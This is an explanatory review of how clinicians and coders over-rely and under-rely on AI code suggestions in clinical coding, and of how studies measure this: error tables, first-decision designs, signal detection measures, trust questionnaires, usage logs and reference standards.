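# Over-trust and under-trust in AI suggestions for clinical coding, and how to measure them

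## What clinical coding is and where AI suggestions enter it

Clinical coding means turning the record of a patient's care into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Hospitals send the codes to whoever pays for the care, and health authorities and researchers use them to count diseases and compare hospitals. Many countries take their diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The United States has its own version, ICD-10-CM, which Taiwan also uses, and a separate set for hospital procedures, ICD-10-PCS. American doctors bill for procedures and visits with a third set, CPT, which the American Medical Association publishes.

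Software now proposes many of these codes, and a clinician or a coder (someone whose job is to assign or check codes) then accepts, changes or rejects them. They may accept a wrong code or overlook a condition because the software overlooked it, or they may reject a correct code. Researchers have studied both kinds of error, using methods that differ widely in what they can detect.

### From a discharge summary to codes

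An invented discharge summary shows what the task involves:

> Woman of 68 with fever and cough. Chest X-ray: pneumonia. Intravenous antibiotics for four days. Long-standing high blood pressure; stayed on amlodipine, daily readings. Kidney stone in 2011, no trouble since. Sodium slightly low on first day. Home on day five.

In the United States, the coder would follow the CDC's current rulebook, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026). The coder first looks for the principal diagnosis, the condition found, after study, to be chiefly responsible for the admission. Here it is pneumonia, code J18.9. Fever and cough cannot be the principal diagnosis because the doctors found the disease causing them.

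Another condition counts if it called for evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or extra nursing or monitoring. The coder adds I10 for the high blood pressure because the patient took a drug for it and nurses measured it every day. The coder leaves out the kidney stone because it belongs to an earlier episode and had no bearing on this stay. Using N20.0, the code for a current kidney stone, would be an error. If the old stone had influenced the treatment, the coder could have used a history code, which marks a condition as past. The coder also leaves out the low sodium unless the doctor indicates that it mattered.

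The correct code depends on the care setting and the wording of the record. Under the CDC rules, a hospital coder would still record pneumonia if the summary read "probable pneumonia", but for an outpatient visit the coder would record the symptoms instead.

Real records are much longer than this one. Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group that has bought an AI coding tool, says its staff typically review over 100 documents per case and choose from more than 140,000 codes, and that this can take up to an hour. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that certified coding specialists in Taiwan need 22 minutes on average for an inpatient record. According to the review *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management*, coders look for diseases in discharge diagnoses, progress notes and examination results, and for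 procedures mainly in operative notes.

Many codes have similar meanings. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of K14.8, "Other diseases of tongue", and K14.9, "Disease of tongue, unspecified", from a Norwegian set of more than 20,000 codes. Code sets also change every year. ICD-10-CM gained 190 codes and lost 30 in October 2026 (Revenue Cycle Advisor, *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released*, 2026), and CPT gains 299 for 2027 (Twenter, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*, 2026). A tool trained on older records has no examples of the new codes.

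### Who codes, and how often they are wrong

In the United States and the United Kingdom, coding is a profession with its own advanced training, and Taiwanese hospitals also employ certified specialists. In Scandinavian hospitals, junior doctors commonly assign the codes and medical secretaries check them, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025). The same software suggestion may therefore reach a specialist who knows the coding rules well, or a junior doctor who knows the patient but has had little training in coding.

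People make many coding errors without any software, although the usual figures need careful reading. Chomutare and colleagues report that 22% of main diagnoses were wrong in Swedish hospital cancer care. They also cite Norway's Office of the Auditor General, which found errors in up to 40% of main diagnoses for lung disease in selected patient records from 2017.

The Swedish figure appears to come from Jacobsson and Serdén (2013), in *Kodningskvalitet i patientregistret*, a report for the National Board of Health and Welfare on data from 2011. They found that 78% of inpatient cancer treatments were correctly coded with the treatment as the main diagnosis. Swedish rules make chemotherapy or radiotherapy the main diagnosis when it is the reason for the stay, and the other 22% presumably broke that rule. Jacobsson and Serdén checked the national register by computer without comparing it with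 patient records, so their figure is little evidence of how often the cancer itself had the wrong code. The 2024 trial protocol by Chomutare and colleagues restates the figure as 20% of main diagnoses, without mentioning cancer.

Neither number is a general error rate for unaided coders. The Norwegian one is an upper value from selected records, and experts often disagree about the right code. Both still suggest that human coders are far from perfect. Their errors matter for the software too, because developers usually train it on codes that people assigned. Chomutare and colleagues acknowledge that unverified codes in their training data may have affected their tool, especially for rare codes.

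### Four arrangements

Computer-assisted coding is the general name for software that proposes codes from the record for a person to review. Hospitals can use it at different points in the coding process, and some now let it complete the coding. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
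| Ranked list of suggested codes | Several candidates to choose from | No code enters the record |
| Pre-filled codes | Codes already in place | The tool's codes stand |
| Check after coding | A query about finished coding | The earlier codes stand |
| Autonomous coding | Only the exceptions | The tool's codes go on the bill |

Easy-ICD, the tool in the Scandinavian trial, lists five to seven codes for each text. Five come from a language model, and up to two more come from a program that matches the wording of the note against code descriptions. The user picks one or more. Oracle (2026) announced a related product for American doctors in August 2026. It analyses the conversation during a visit and suggests codes for the doctor's fee. The clinician reviews and confirms the codes before submission.

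When codes are pre-filled, the person must instead act to remove a mistake. This may matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Annotation is simpler than clinical coding, but deleting a pre-filled code and searching for the right one also takes extra effort.

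When software checks codes after a person has assigned them, the person still makes the first decision. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* (Shin, 2026) describes such a check at an 820-bed Korean hospital. Each night a program applies the insurer's criteria, using written rules and no learned model, and in the morning it emails coders a list of doubtful cases. Over twelve months it screened 17,138 diagnoses or hospital episodes and flagged 576, of which coders confirmed 50 as errors. Reviewing the flagged cases took them an estimated 1 to 1.5 hours a week. AKASA, a Californian company, sells an AI tool for this kind of check. It reviews every case before billing, and coders accept or reject its recommendations.

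On 2 October 2026, the same company announced what it called an autonomous platform for coding and documentation (AKASA, 2026). Pennic (2026), in *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI*, reports the company's claims that the software codes an inpatient stay in under 90 seconds, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a human coder, and that it matched or beat expert coders in blinded comparisons by a third party. AKASA says the cases in those comparisons represent 65% to 85% of inpatient volume. Fifteen months earlier, Chomutare and colleagues had called fully automatic coding nearly impossible with the methods of the day.

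Once coders see only the exceptions, nobody accepts or rejects most of the codes. The decision to rely on the tool then lies mainly with the managers who define what counts as an exception.

### Trust, reliance and how they fail

Trust is what a person believes or feels about a tool, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's suggestions. A coder expresses trust when she rates the software as dependable in a survey, and relies on it when she accepts its J18.9 for the pneumonia patient. Trust and reliance often go together. In the annotation experiment, for example, people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer of its errors. But a coder with a low opinion of the tool may still accept everything it offers at the end of a long shift.

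Suppose the software suggests J18.9 and N20.0 for the invented summary but misses I10, the code for high blood pressure. A coder who accepts N20.0, the code for the 2011 kidney stone, over-relies on the tool. So does a coder who leaves out I10 because the software didn't suggest it, when she would have added it working alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software security, gives the standard names for these errors from automation research. Following incorrect advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem that the aid did not flag is an error of omission.

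Under-reliance is the reverse. The software correctly offers I10, and the coder dismisses it, perhaps because yesterday's suggestions were full of old conditions.

It is hard to tell whether the tool caused the mistake, because the finished record looks the same either way. A coder who would have forgotten the blood pressure anyway has made an ordinary coding error. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs some evidence of what the coder would have done without help. The acceptance rate, which is the share of all suggestions that people accept, does not provide it.

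The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Experience may protect against this bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, linked professional experience to less dependence on the system. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a program's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when the program performs better than the person.

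Under-reliance can also have less psychological causes. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. Coding checks can produce many false alarms. In the Korean hospital, 526 of the 576 flags were not errors. For the diagnoses that the insurer refuses most often, coders confirmed only 13 of 360 flags. Shin does not report that coders began to ignore the list, but that many false alarms would give them a reason to. He also writes that repeated refusals push coders towards cautious under-coding. A coder in that position might reject a correct suggestion to avoid another refused claim.

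### What the failures cost

The most immediate cost is financial. Many payers sort hospital stays into diagnosis-related groups, which contain medically similar stays that need similar resources, and pay a set price for each stay based on its group. A single secondary diagnosis can move a stay into a higher-priced group. Jacobsson and Serdén found that as Swedish regions recorded more secondary codes, more stays fell into the groups for complicated cases. Accepting an unsupported code can therefore overcharge the payer. Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* that one study by US insurers put the extra cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025.

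Upcoding, the practice of assigning codes that bring higher payment than the record supports, can also put the hospital in legal trouble. The US False Claims Act covers providers who bill government programmes with reckless disregard for whether a claim is true. A hospital whose coders accept AI suggestions without reading them would find it harder to show that it had taken care.

Wrong codes also affect patients and people who use the data. N20.0 would wrongly record a current kidney stone for the woman in the example, and her next doctor might order tests because of it. Chomutare and colleagues write that poor documentation often leads to inappropriate treatment and follow-up. The same errors enter national statistics. Sweden uses its patient register for research, for international statistics, and to calculate how to even out funding between municipalities.

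Missing codes also distort statistics. Corti (2026), a company that sells coding software, says it found three times as many suicide attempts in Danish patient data as coders had recorded. If a tool suggests the correct code for such a case and the coder rejects it, the case stays out of the count.

A Belgian study gives some idea of what a hospital could lose by ignoring good AI suggestions. In *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo compared AI and human coding for 18,515 stays at the university hospital in Liège in 2025. Both produced the same payment group for 10,312 stays. In some of the others, the AI's codes implied a more severe illness, and 25 professional coders reviewed 2,563 of these to check whether the extra diagnoses were real. Many were clinically valid. Heirman and colleagues estimated the gain at 15% more "justified capacity", equivalent to 7.67 beds,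 but judged the AI unreliable on its own. The review could not show what the AI had missed because it covered only stays where the AI had raised the severity.

Both failures waste time. A coder who wrongly rejects a suggestion has spent time reading it and must then find the code by hand. If a coder accepts a wrong code, the hospital may have to revisit it after the claim is refused, and Korean hospitals learn of a refusal 9 to 18 months after the patient has gone home.

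Some tools also learn from their users. AKASA advertises that every review helps its software adapt. Such a tool may become more likely to repeat a wrong code if a coder accepts it, and less likely to repeat a correct code if a coder rejects it.

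## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

To measure whether a coder relies on a tool too much or too little, a researcher needs to know which codes were correct, which ones the tool suggested, and what the coder did about each code. Researchers judge correctness against a reference standard, the set of codes they treat as correct for the study. Experts dispute many of those codes, but the calculations below assume they are correct.

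### Counting what the coder does

Suppose a batch of records has 500 true codes. The tool suggests 480 codes, of which 400 are right and 80 are wrong, and it misses the other 100. The coder accepts 380 of the right suggestions and 24 of the wrong ones. She also adds 40 of the missed codes from her own reading of the records, and no wrong codes of her own.

| What the tool did | Code enters the record | Code stays out | Total |
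|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested a correct code | 380 accepted | 20 rejected | 400 |
| Suggested a wrong code | 24 accepted | 56 rejected | 80 |
| Was silent about a true code | 40 added | 60 not added | 100 |

Each row gives one error rate:

- Wrong suggestions accepted: 24 of 80, or 30%.
- Correct suggestions rejected: 20 of 400, or 5%.
- Missed codes not added: 60 of 100, or 60%.

Accepted wrong suggestions and missed codes that nobody added are possible signs of over-reliance. Rejected correct suggestions are the sign of under-reliance.

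A study of the finished records alone would miss all of this. Coding researchers often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned codes that are right) and recall (the share of true codes that were assigned). Working alone, the tool has a precision of 400/480 and a recall of 400/500, which gives an F1 of 0.816. With the coder, the records contain 444 codes, 420 of them right, and F1 rises to 0.890. The coder has improved on the tool, but the F1 score doesn't show that she also let through almost a third of its wrong codes and overlooked most of the codes it missed.

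The acceptance rate is even less informative. The coder accepted 404 of 480 suggestions, or 84%. A second coder, B, could reach the same 84% by accepting 334 right suggestions and 70 wrong ones. If she also adds 40 missed codes, the two compare as follows:

| | Tool alone | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | – | 84% | 84% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 30% | 87.5% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | – | 5% | 16.5% |
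| F1 score | 0.816 | 0.890 | 0.792 |

Coder B makes the tool's output worse. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell her from coder A.

Research on AI advice in general has the same weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that had at least one objective measure of misplaced reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither agreement nor switching shows whether the person was right to follow the advice.

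The row for codes the tool doesn't suggest needs special care in clinical coding. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* gives separate percentages for how often screeners agree with the aid when it reports a forbidden object and how often they agree when it reports none. (Researchers in that field call the first "compliance" and keep the word "reliance" for the second, a narrower meaning than the one used here.) A baggage aid gives a verdict on every bag, but a coding tool implicitly reports "none" for more than 100,000 codes on every record. A coder doing her job properly will agree with nearly all of these omissions, so the useful denominator is the 100 true codes that the tool missed.

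### What the coder would have done alone

Some of the 60 omissions may be ordinary coding errors. Suppose comparable coders work through the same records without the tool and miss only 25 of those 100 codes. The tool then accounts for the other 35 omissions. If the unaided coders also missed 60, the tool would have done no harm here, and the codes would just be hard to find.

The 35 is a net figure. The tool may have distracted the coder from 40 codes and freed enough time for her to find five she would otherwise have missed. A comparison between groups cannot separate these effects or identify which of the 60 codes the tool caused her to miss.

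Accepted wrong suggestions need the same comparison with unaided coding. In the pneumonia case from the previous section, some coders would have assigned the code for a current kidney stone without a suggestion. If unaided coders assign 10 of the 80 wrong codes, only 14 of the 24 accepted ones can be attributed to the tool.

A coder who rejects a correct suggestion has under-relied on the tool, whatever she would have done alone. Comparing her final coding with what she would have coded alone shows the effect of the rejection. If she would have left the code out anyway, the record is no worse than it would have been without the tool, and the hospital has only missed a chance to improve it.

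### Asking for a first decision

A researcher can also ask each person to decide before seeing the AI's answer, then make a final decision after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 experiments. The design supports two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

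Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

> Relative AI reliance = cases where the person then changed to the right answer ÷ all cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

> Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong

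Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Someone who never changes their initial answer has the opposite scores.

For example, suppose Coder A first codes the records alone. She enters 300 of the 400 codes that the tool will correctly suggest, and after seeing the suggestions she adopts 80 of the other 100. Her relative AI reliance is therefore 80/100, or 0.80. Of the tool's 80 wrong suggestions, 10 match mistakes she had already made herself. She rejects 56 of the other 70 and accepts 14, so her relative self-reliance is 56/70, also 0.80. Her totals are the same as before, 380 right and 24 wrong, but the first pass shows that 10 of the wrong codes were her own.

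The formulas exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people's estimates of their own competence, explains that such agreement is not a clear sign of reliance. Excluding these cases leaves fewer to measure. A coder who is usually right will rarely be wrong where the tool is right, so her relative AI reliance may be calculated from only a few codes.

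More seriously, the first decision changes the task. A coder who must code the record alone has to read all of it. By the time she sees the tool's list, she has probably found about 75 of the 100 codes that the tool missed, as the unaided coders above did. She is unlikely to delete them just because the tool did not suggest them, so the tool can hardly cause omissions. The procedure also removes any time savings, and it cannot reproduce a workflow in which codes are pre-filled.

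People may also defend an answer once they have given it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on lesions seen during colonoscopy. People mostly under-relied, adopting the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and contradicted their own judgement, and keeping their own correct answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong and contradicted them. Coders who see the suggestions before forming an opinion could behave quite differently, so a low score for relative AI reliance in an experiment is weak evidence that hospital coders reject good suggestions.

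Most of the evidence behind these measures also comes from people with no training in the task. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, applied both formulas to lay people who had to choose between diagnoses of common cold, influenza and dengue.

For assisted coding, a separate group that works without the tool is usually the better comparison. It leaves the assisted coders' task unchanged, but it gives only an average effect. Recording coders' first decisions before they see the suggestion is more useful for studying how an individual coder resolves a disagreement with the tool.

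### Separating judgement from habit

A coder who accepts 95% of correct AI suggestions and 30% of incorrect ones may judge suggestions well, or may judge them only moderately well and tend to accept most of them. Signal detection theory uses the two rates to calculate separate measures of discrimination, which is how well the coder tells correct suggestions from incorrect ones, and response bias, which is the coder's overall tendency to accept or reject suggestions.

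Berger and colleagues apply it to advice. Accepting a correct suggestion is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. The calculation converts each rate to a *z* value, its position on the normal curve in standard deviations. A rate of 50% has a *z* of 0, 95% has 1.645, and 30% has −0.524. Then:

> Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate) = 1.645 + 0.524 ≈ 2.17
>
> Bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (1.645 − 0.524) ≈ −0.56

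Sensitivity is the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A coder with zero sensitivity accepts both equally often. The standard model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also uses for people working with automated aids, represents right and wrong suggestions as two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Coder A's *d′* is 2.17, so her curves overlap only partly and she can usually tell the two kinds of suggestion apart. Coder B has the same acceptance rate but a *d′* of about −0.18, so she does slightly worse than chance.

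Bias is the general tendency to accept or reject suggestions. A negative value, like coder A's, means the coder leans towards accepting them. A coder with the same sensitivity as coder A but no bias would accept about 86% of right suggestions and 14% of wrong ones.

Some lean towards accepting makes sense because five out of six of the tool's suggestions are right, so a value of −0.56 does not prove over-reliance. Coder A makes 44 errors on the 480 suggestions (20 wrongly rejected and 24 wrongly accepted). The unbiased coder would make about 67, because she would reject many more correct codes.

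How far a coder should lean depends on how often the tool is right and on what each error costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for a person looking for errors in an AI's draft. Turned round to fit the acceptance of codes, and leaving out any separate rewards for correct responses, it is:

> *β*\* = (wrong suggestions ÷ right suggestions) × (cost of accepting a wrong code ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

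Here *β*\* is how strong the evidence for a code should be before the coder accepts it, and the best bias is *c*\* = ln(*β*\*) ÷ *d′*. If both errors are equally serious, *β*\* is 80/400, or 0.2, and the best bias is about −0.74, which makes Coder A slightly too strict. Her actual bias is ideal if accepting a wrong code is about one and a half times as serious as rejecting a right one. If it is five times as serious, perhaps because the hospital fears an audit, the best bias is zero and she accepts too readily. Whether her behaviour counts as over-reliance therefore depends on how the hospital weighs the two errors.

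Neither number accounts for codes the tool missed, so a study still has to report the 60% separately. The formulas also fail when a coder accepts every right suggestion or no wrong ones, because *z* is then infinite. Peh and colleagues give the usual correction, which adds half to the count and one to the total, so that 400 out of 400 becomes 400.5 out of 401. With few wrong suggestions, this correction can change the result noticeably, which is one reason sample size matters.

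### Trust questionnaires

The most common questionnaire about trust, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

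One 12-item trust questionnaire was designed with trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable items and average all 12. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with 1,485 people, who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single score fitted the data poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. This seems plausible for clinical coding too, since a coder may trust a tool with common diagnoses and still be wary of it.

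McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, calling the scale valid and reliable. They also developed a three-item version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly. In their first two studies, each with 270 Americans, people read a short story about an AI product, such as a medical diagnosis app, and then answered the questions. People gave much higher trust scores when the story described a system that had worked well. The researchers averaged all 12 items into a single score, but their own analysis gives little support for this because it also found two groups of answers.

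According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available scales, Körber's questionnaire has 19 items on reliability and competence, familiarity, trust, understanding and the developers' intentions. Schaefer's scale, made for robots, has people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way. A version of it might suit coders, who could estimate how many suggestions in a hundred are right. Researchers could then compare the estimate with the tool's actual precision, which they couldn't do with an average rating such as 5.2 out of 7.

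A questionnaire is validated only for the wording and setting in which it has been tested. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items, often by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and note that researchers rarely check the altered version. Many other researchers write their own questions or ask just one. Neither validation study was about clinical coding. Some statements, such as the one about harmful or injurious outcomes, may mean something different to a coder than to someone imagining a self-driving car.

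### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

In McGrath and colleagues' first study, trust together with the other predictors explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people intended to follow the system. But participants were reporting their intentions about an imagined product, minutes after answering the trust questions. The link is weaker for actual decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust and intention scale and how often they followed an AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation.

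*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026; first released in 2025) studied both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI suggestions. Two groups of 30 lay people with university degrees answered school science questions, and 20 doctors chose diagnoses from a patient's age, sex and symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and confidence figure, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One lay group had an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time. The other lay group and the doctors had an AI that was right 71% of the time and whose confidence matched its accuracy.

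Srinivasan and Thomason then looked at the problems where the person and the AI had disagreed, and compared each decision with the trust rating from the previous problem. Across the three groups, trust correlated with switching to the AI's answer at 0.80 to 0.95. It correlated with over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people switched to, at 0.50 to 0.78, and with under-reliance, the share of right advice that they refused, at −0.74 to −0.90. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

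These correlations look far stronger than the 0.425, but they are not comparable with it because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, sorted them by trust rating, and correlated the ratings with the average behaviour at each level. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals and between cases. The correlations show that acceptance rises with trust on average, but they do not show that one coder's rating would predict her next decision nearly as accurately.

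The study also differs from coding in important ways. The doctors came from an online recruitment site and earned two dollars plus ten cents for each correct answer. Everyone learned the right answer within seconds, but a coder may hear nothing until a claim comes back months later, if at all, so she would have much less evidence for judging how far to trust the AI.

Further experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason in the same study suggest that the rating is still useful. Showing people an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5 reduced under-reliance in those moments by 13–31%. Showing reasons the AI might be wrong only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Showing supporting explanations on every problem worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

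A trust rating can also rise for poor reasons. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), Hussain, Lam and colleagues gave 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from a simulated AI model. When the two conflicted, most physicians moved towards the treatment supported by the model's predictions, often before seeing anything about how its developers had trained or tested it. After reading about the model's quality, they rated it as more reliable, yet most could not describe the tests they had just read about. Hussain and colleagues see a tendency towards automation bias in these results. The cases had no agreed right answer, though, so the shift is better evidence that the model influenced the physicians than that it led them into error.

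Trust scores are worth collecting when evaluating a coding tool because they may explain coders' behavior, but they cannot replace counts of that behavior.

### Indirect signs in the usage record

Hospitals are more likely to have software logs than questionnaires or a reference standard. Logs can show whether a coder overrode or edited a suggestion, opened the source document or took longer to decide, but these behaviours do not necessarily indicate healthy scepticism.

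Overrides are the easiest to count. But the override rate is just 100% minus the acceptance rate, and it is 16% for both coder A and coder B. A low rate may mean that coders have stopped checking or that the tool is good. A sudden fall in the rate when the tool has not changed would be more worrying than a low rate alone.

Editing a suggested code is somewhat better evidence that the coder is paying attention. A coder who replaces J18.9, the unspecified pneumonia code, with a more specific one has probably read the note. However, most logs would record this edit as a rejection and an addition, which makes a helpful suggestion look like a failed one.

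The time a coder spends on a suggestion is hard to interpret alone. Two seconds may be enough to confirm pneumonia when the word appears in the first line of the summary, and two minutes may mean that the case was hard or that the coder took a phone call. Some evidence suggests that haste contributes to over-reliance. When Srinivasan and Thomason made highly trusting lay people wait ten seconds before their final answer, over-reliance fell. This supports slowing people down in a test, but it doesn't establish a time below which a coder must be careless.

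Searching further is perhaps the most natural sign of doubt. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from their session histories, using features such as how often the AI had recently been right. Estimates from their best method had a correlation of about 0.51 with the reported ratings, and no method scored above 0.5 on F1 for detecting moments of high or low trust. They did not use time or clicks, so a fuller log might give better estimates. Even a perfect estimate of trust would not show whether the codes were right. Logs are most useful for choosing which records an expert should check.

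### Two criticisms of the usual scores

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers on clinical AI are measuring the wrong things. It groups trust, reliance, acceptance and performance under the acronym TRAP, and gives four reasons why high or low scores on these measures may have little to do with clinical value.

Some researchers argue that reliance is rarely all or nothing, because a clinician may take one part of a recommendation and leave the rest. Experiments often give the AI a role it would not have in practice, such as giving a second opinion after the clinician has already made a decision. The AI's task may also be only part of what the clinician is trying to achieve. For example, an experiment would count a wrong diagnosis from the AI as misleading, but on the ward it might prompt a test that helps the patient. Clinicians also find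 unplanned uses for AI, such as showing its explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

All four have parallels in coding. A wrong suggestion of a current kidney stone might send the coder to a page where she finds a different diagnosis that everyone had missed. A table of accepted and rejected codes would record the correct rejection and the added code, but not that the wrong suggestion led her to the added code. Coders may also value the tool mainly because it highlights the relevant sentence, regardless of the code it suggests.

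Still, the criticism has less force for coding than for treatment decisions. Codes are discrete, and the coder's job is to produce a set of them, so the tool's task and hers largely coincide. Partial reliance can be recorded by adding a column to the table for suggestions that the coder changed into the right code. Wrong codes still need to be counted, because a tool that coders find helpful can still put 24 of them into the records. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep trust and reliance measures, but in more realistic experiments that also follow the person's later tasks and final goals. For coding, that would mean measuring the payment group and the time per record as well as each code.

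The other criticism concerns the scores that developers report for their models. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, reviewed research that used MIMIC, a public database of US hospital records from intensive and emergency care, and made eight recommendations:

1. Do not test a method only on the 50 most common codes. In one version of MIMIC these made up just 34% of all code entries, and no hospital stay was fully covered by them.
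2. Report more scores that do not depend on a single confidence threshold, since errors in some codes cost more than in others.
3. Do not rely on the area under the ROC curve, which looks flattering when most codes are absent from most records. Report the area under the precision-recall curve too. One leading model scored above 95% on the former measure and below 70% on the latter.
4. Use the accuracy measures that apply to human coders, including the share of records with every code right.
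5. Look for a manageable subset of cases to automate.
6. Build datasets from other kinds of care.
7. Use MIMIC to develop code suggestion and auditing as well as full automation.
8. Take the order of the codes into account.

On the fourth point, six models each got every code right in at most 1.1% of stays, while human coders in a British study of 50 episodes did so in 54%. The newest of those models dates from 2022, so the gap is out of date, but the same objection can still be made to the choice of scores.

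For assisted coding, Gan and colleagues prefer scores suited to a list of suggestions. Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* suggestions that are right, and recall at *k* is the share of the record's true codes that appear among them. These scores describe the list better than F1 does, but calculating them still doesn't involve a coder. Gan and colleagues therefore call for user studies or field tests that measure accuracy, efficiency, satisfaction and trust, and they name over-trust and under-trust as risks. But this advice is not among the paper's eight numbered recommendations.

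The best reply on behalf of model scores is that they are cheap, repeatable and far from irrelevant. With 40 wrong suggestions instead of 80, coder A would accept 12 wrong codes instead of 24, provided that she stayed as careful as before. A formula from Berger and colleagues shows how much a better model can be expected to help. For yes-or-no decisions, and assuming that person and AI err independently, it is:

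> Joint accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*qH*

Here *p* is the person's accuracy alone and *q* is the AI's. *H* and *F* are the rates at which the person accepts right and wrong advice, respectively, when the two disagree. If the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, and *H* = 0.34 and *F* = 0.20, the averages Berger and colleagues found, together they are right 82.2% of the time. Raising *q* to 90% increases this to 84.5%. Doubling *H* instead, with *q* still at 80% and *F* unchanged, increases it to 87.7%.

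## Disagreement between coders and the choice of a reference standard

The error rates in the previous section depend on a reference standard, which researchers have to get from other coders. Competent coders often choose different codes for the same record, so a suggestion can be right by one reference standard and wrong by another. A coder who accepts that suggestion can therefore look careless in one study but not in another.

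### How much competent coders disagree

*Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, an Amazon study (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), compared two sets of diagnosis codes for the same 110 simulated outpatient visits from ACI-Bench, a public dataset. The first set comes from *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025), in which two people coded each note and disagreements went to arbitration. The second comes from *MedCodER* (Das Baksi, Soba and colleagues, 2025), which relied on one expert coder with over 20 years of experience.

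The two sets agreed on 73% of codes, measured by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes in both sets by the number in either. This measure is strict, because two coders who enter two codes each and share one of them score only 33%.

Two clinical coders then audited the codes, judging whether each was defensible and giving a reason for each rejection. They accepted 202 of the first team's 225 codes and 197 of the second team's 228. Removing the rejected codes raised agreement only to 77%. By a rough calculation that pools all the notes, agreement would have reached about 92% if every rejected code had been used by only one team. The auditors probably also rejected many codes that both teams had used, so two coders can agree on a code that isn't defensible.

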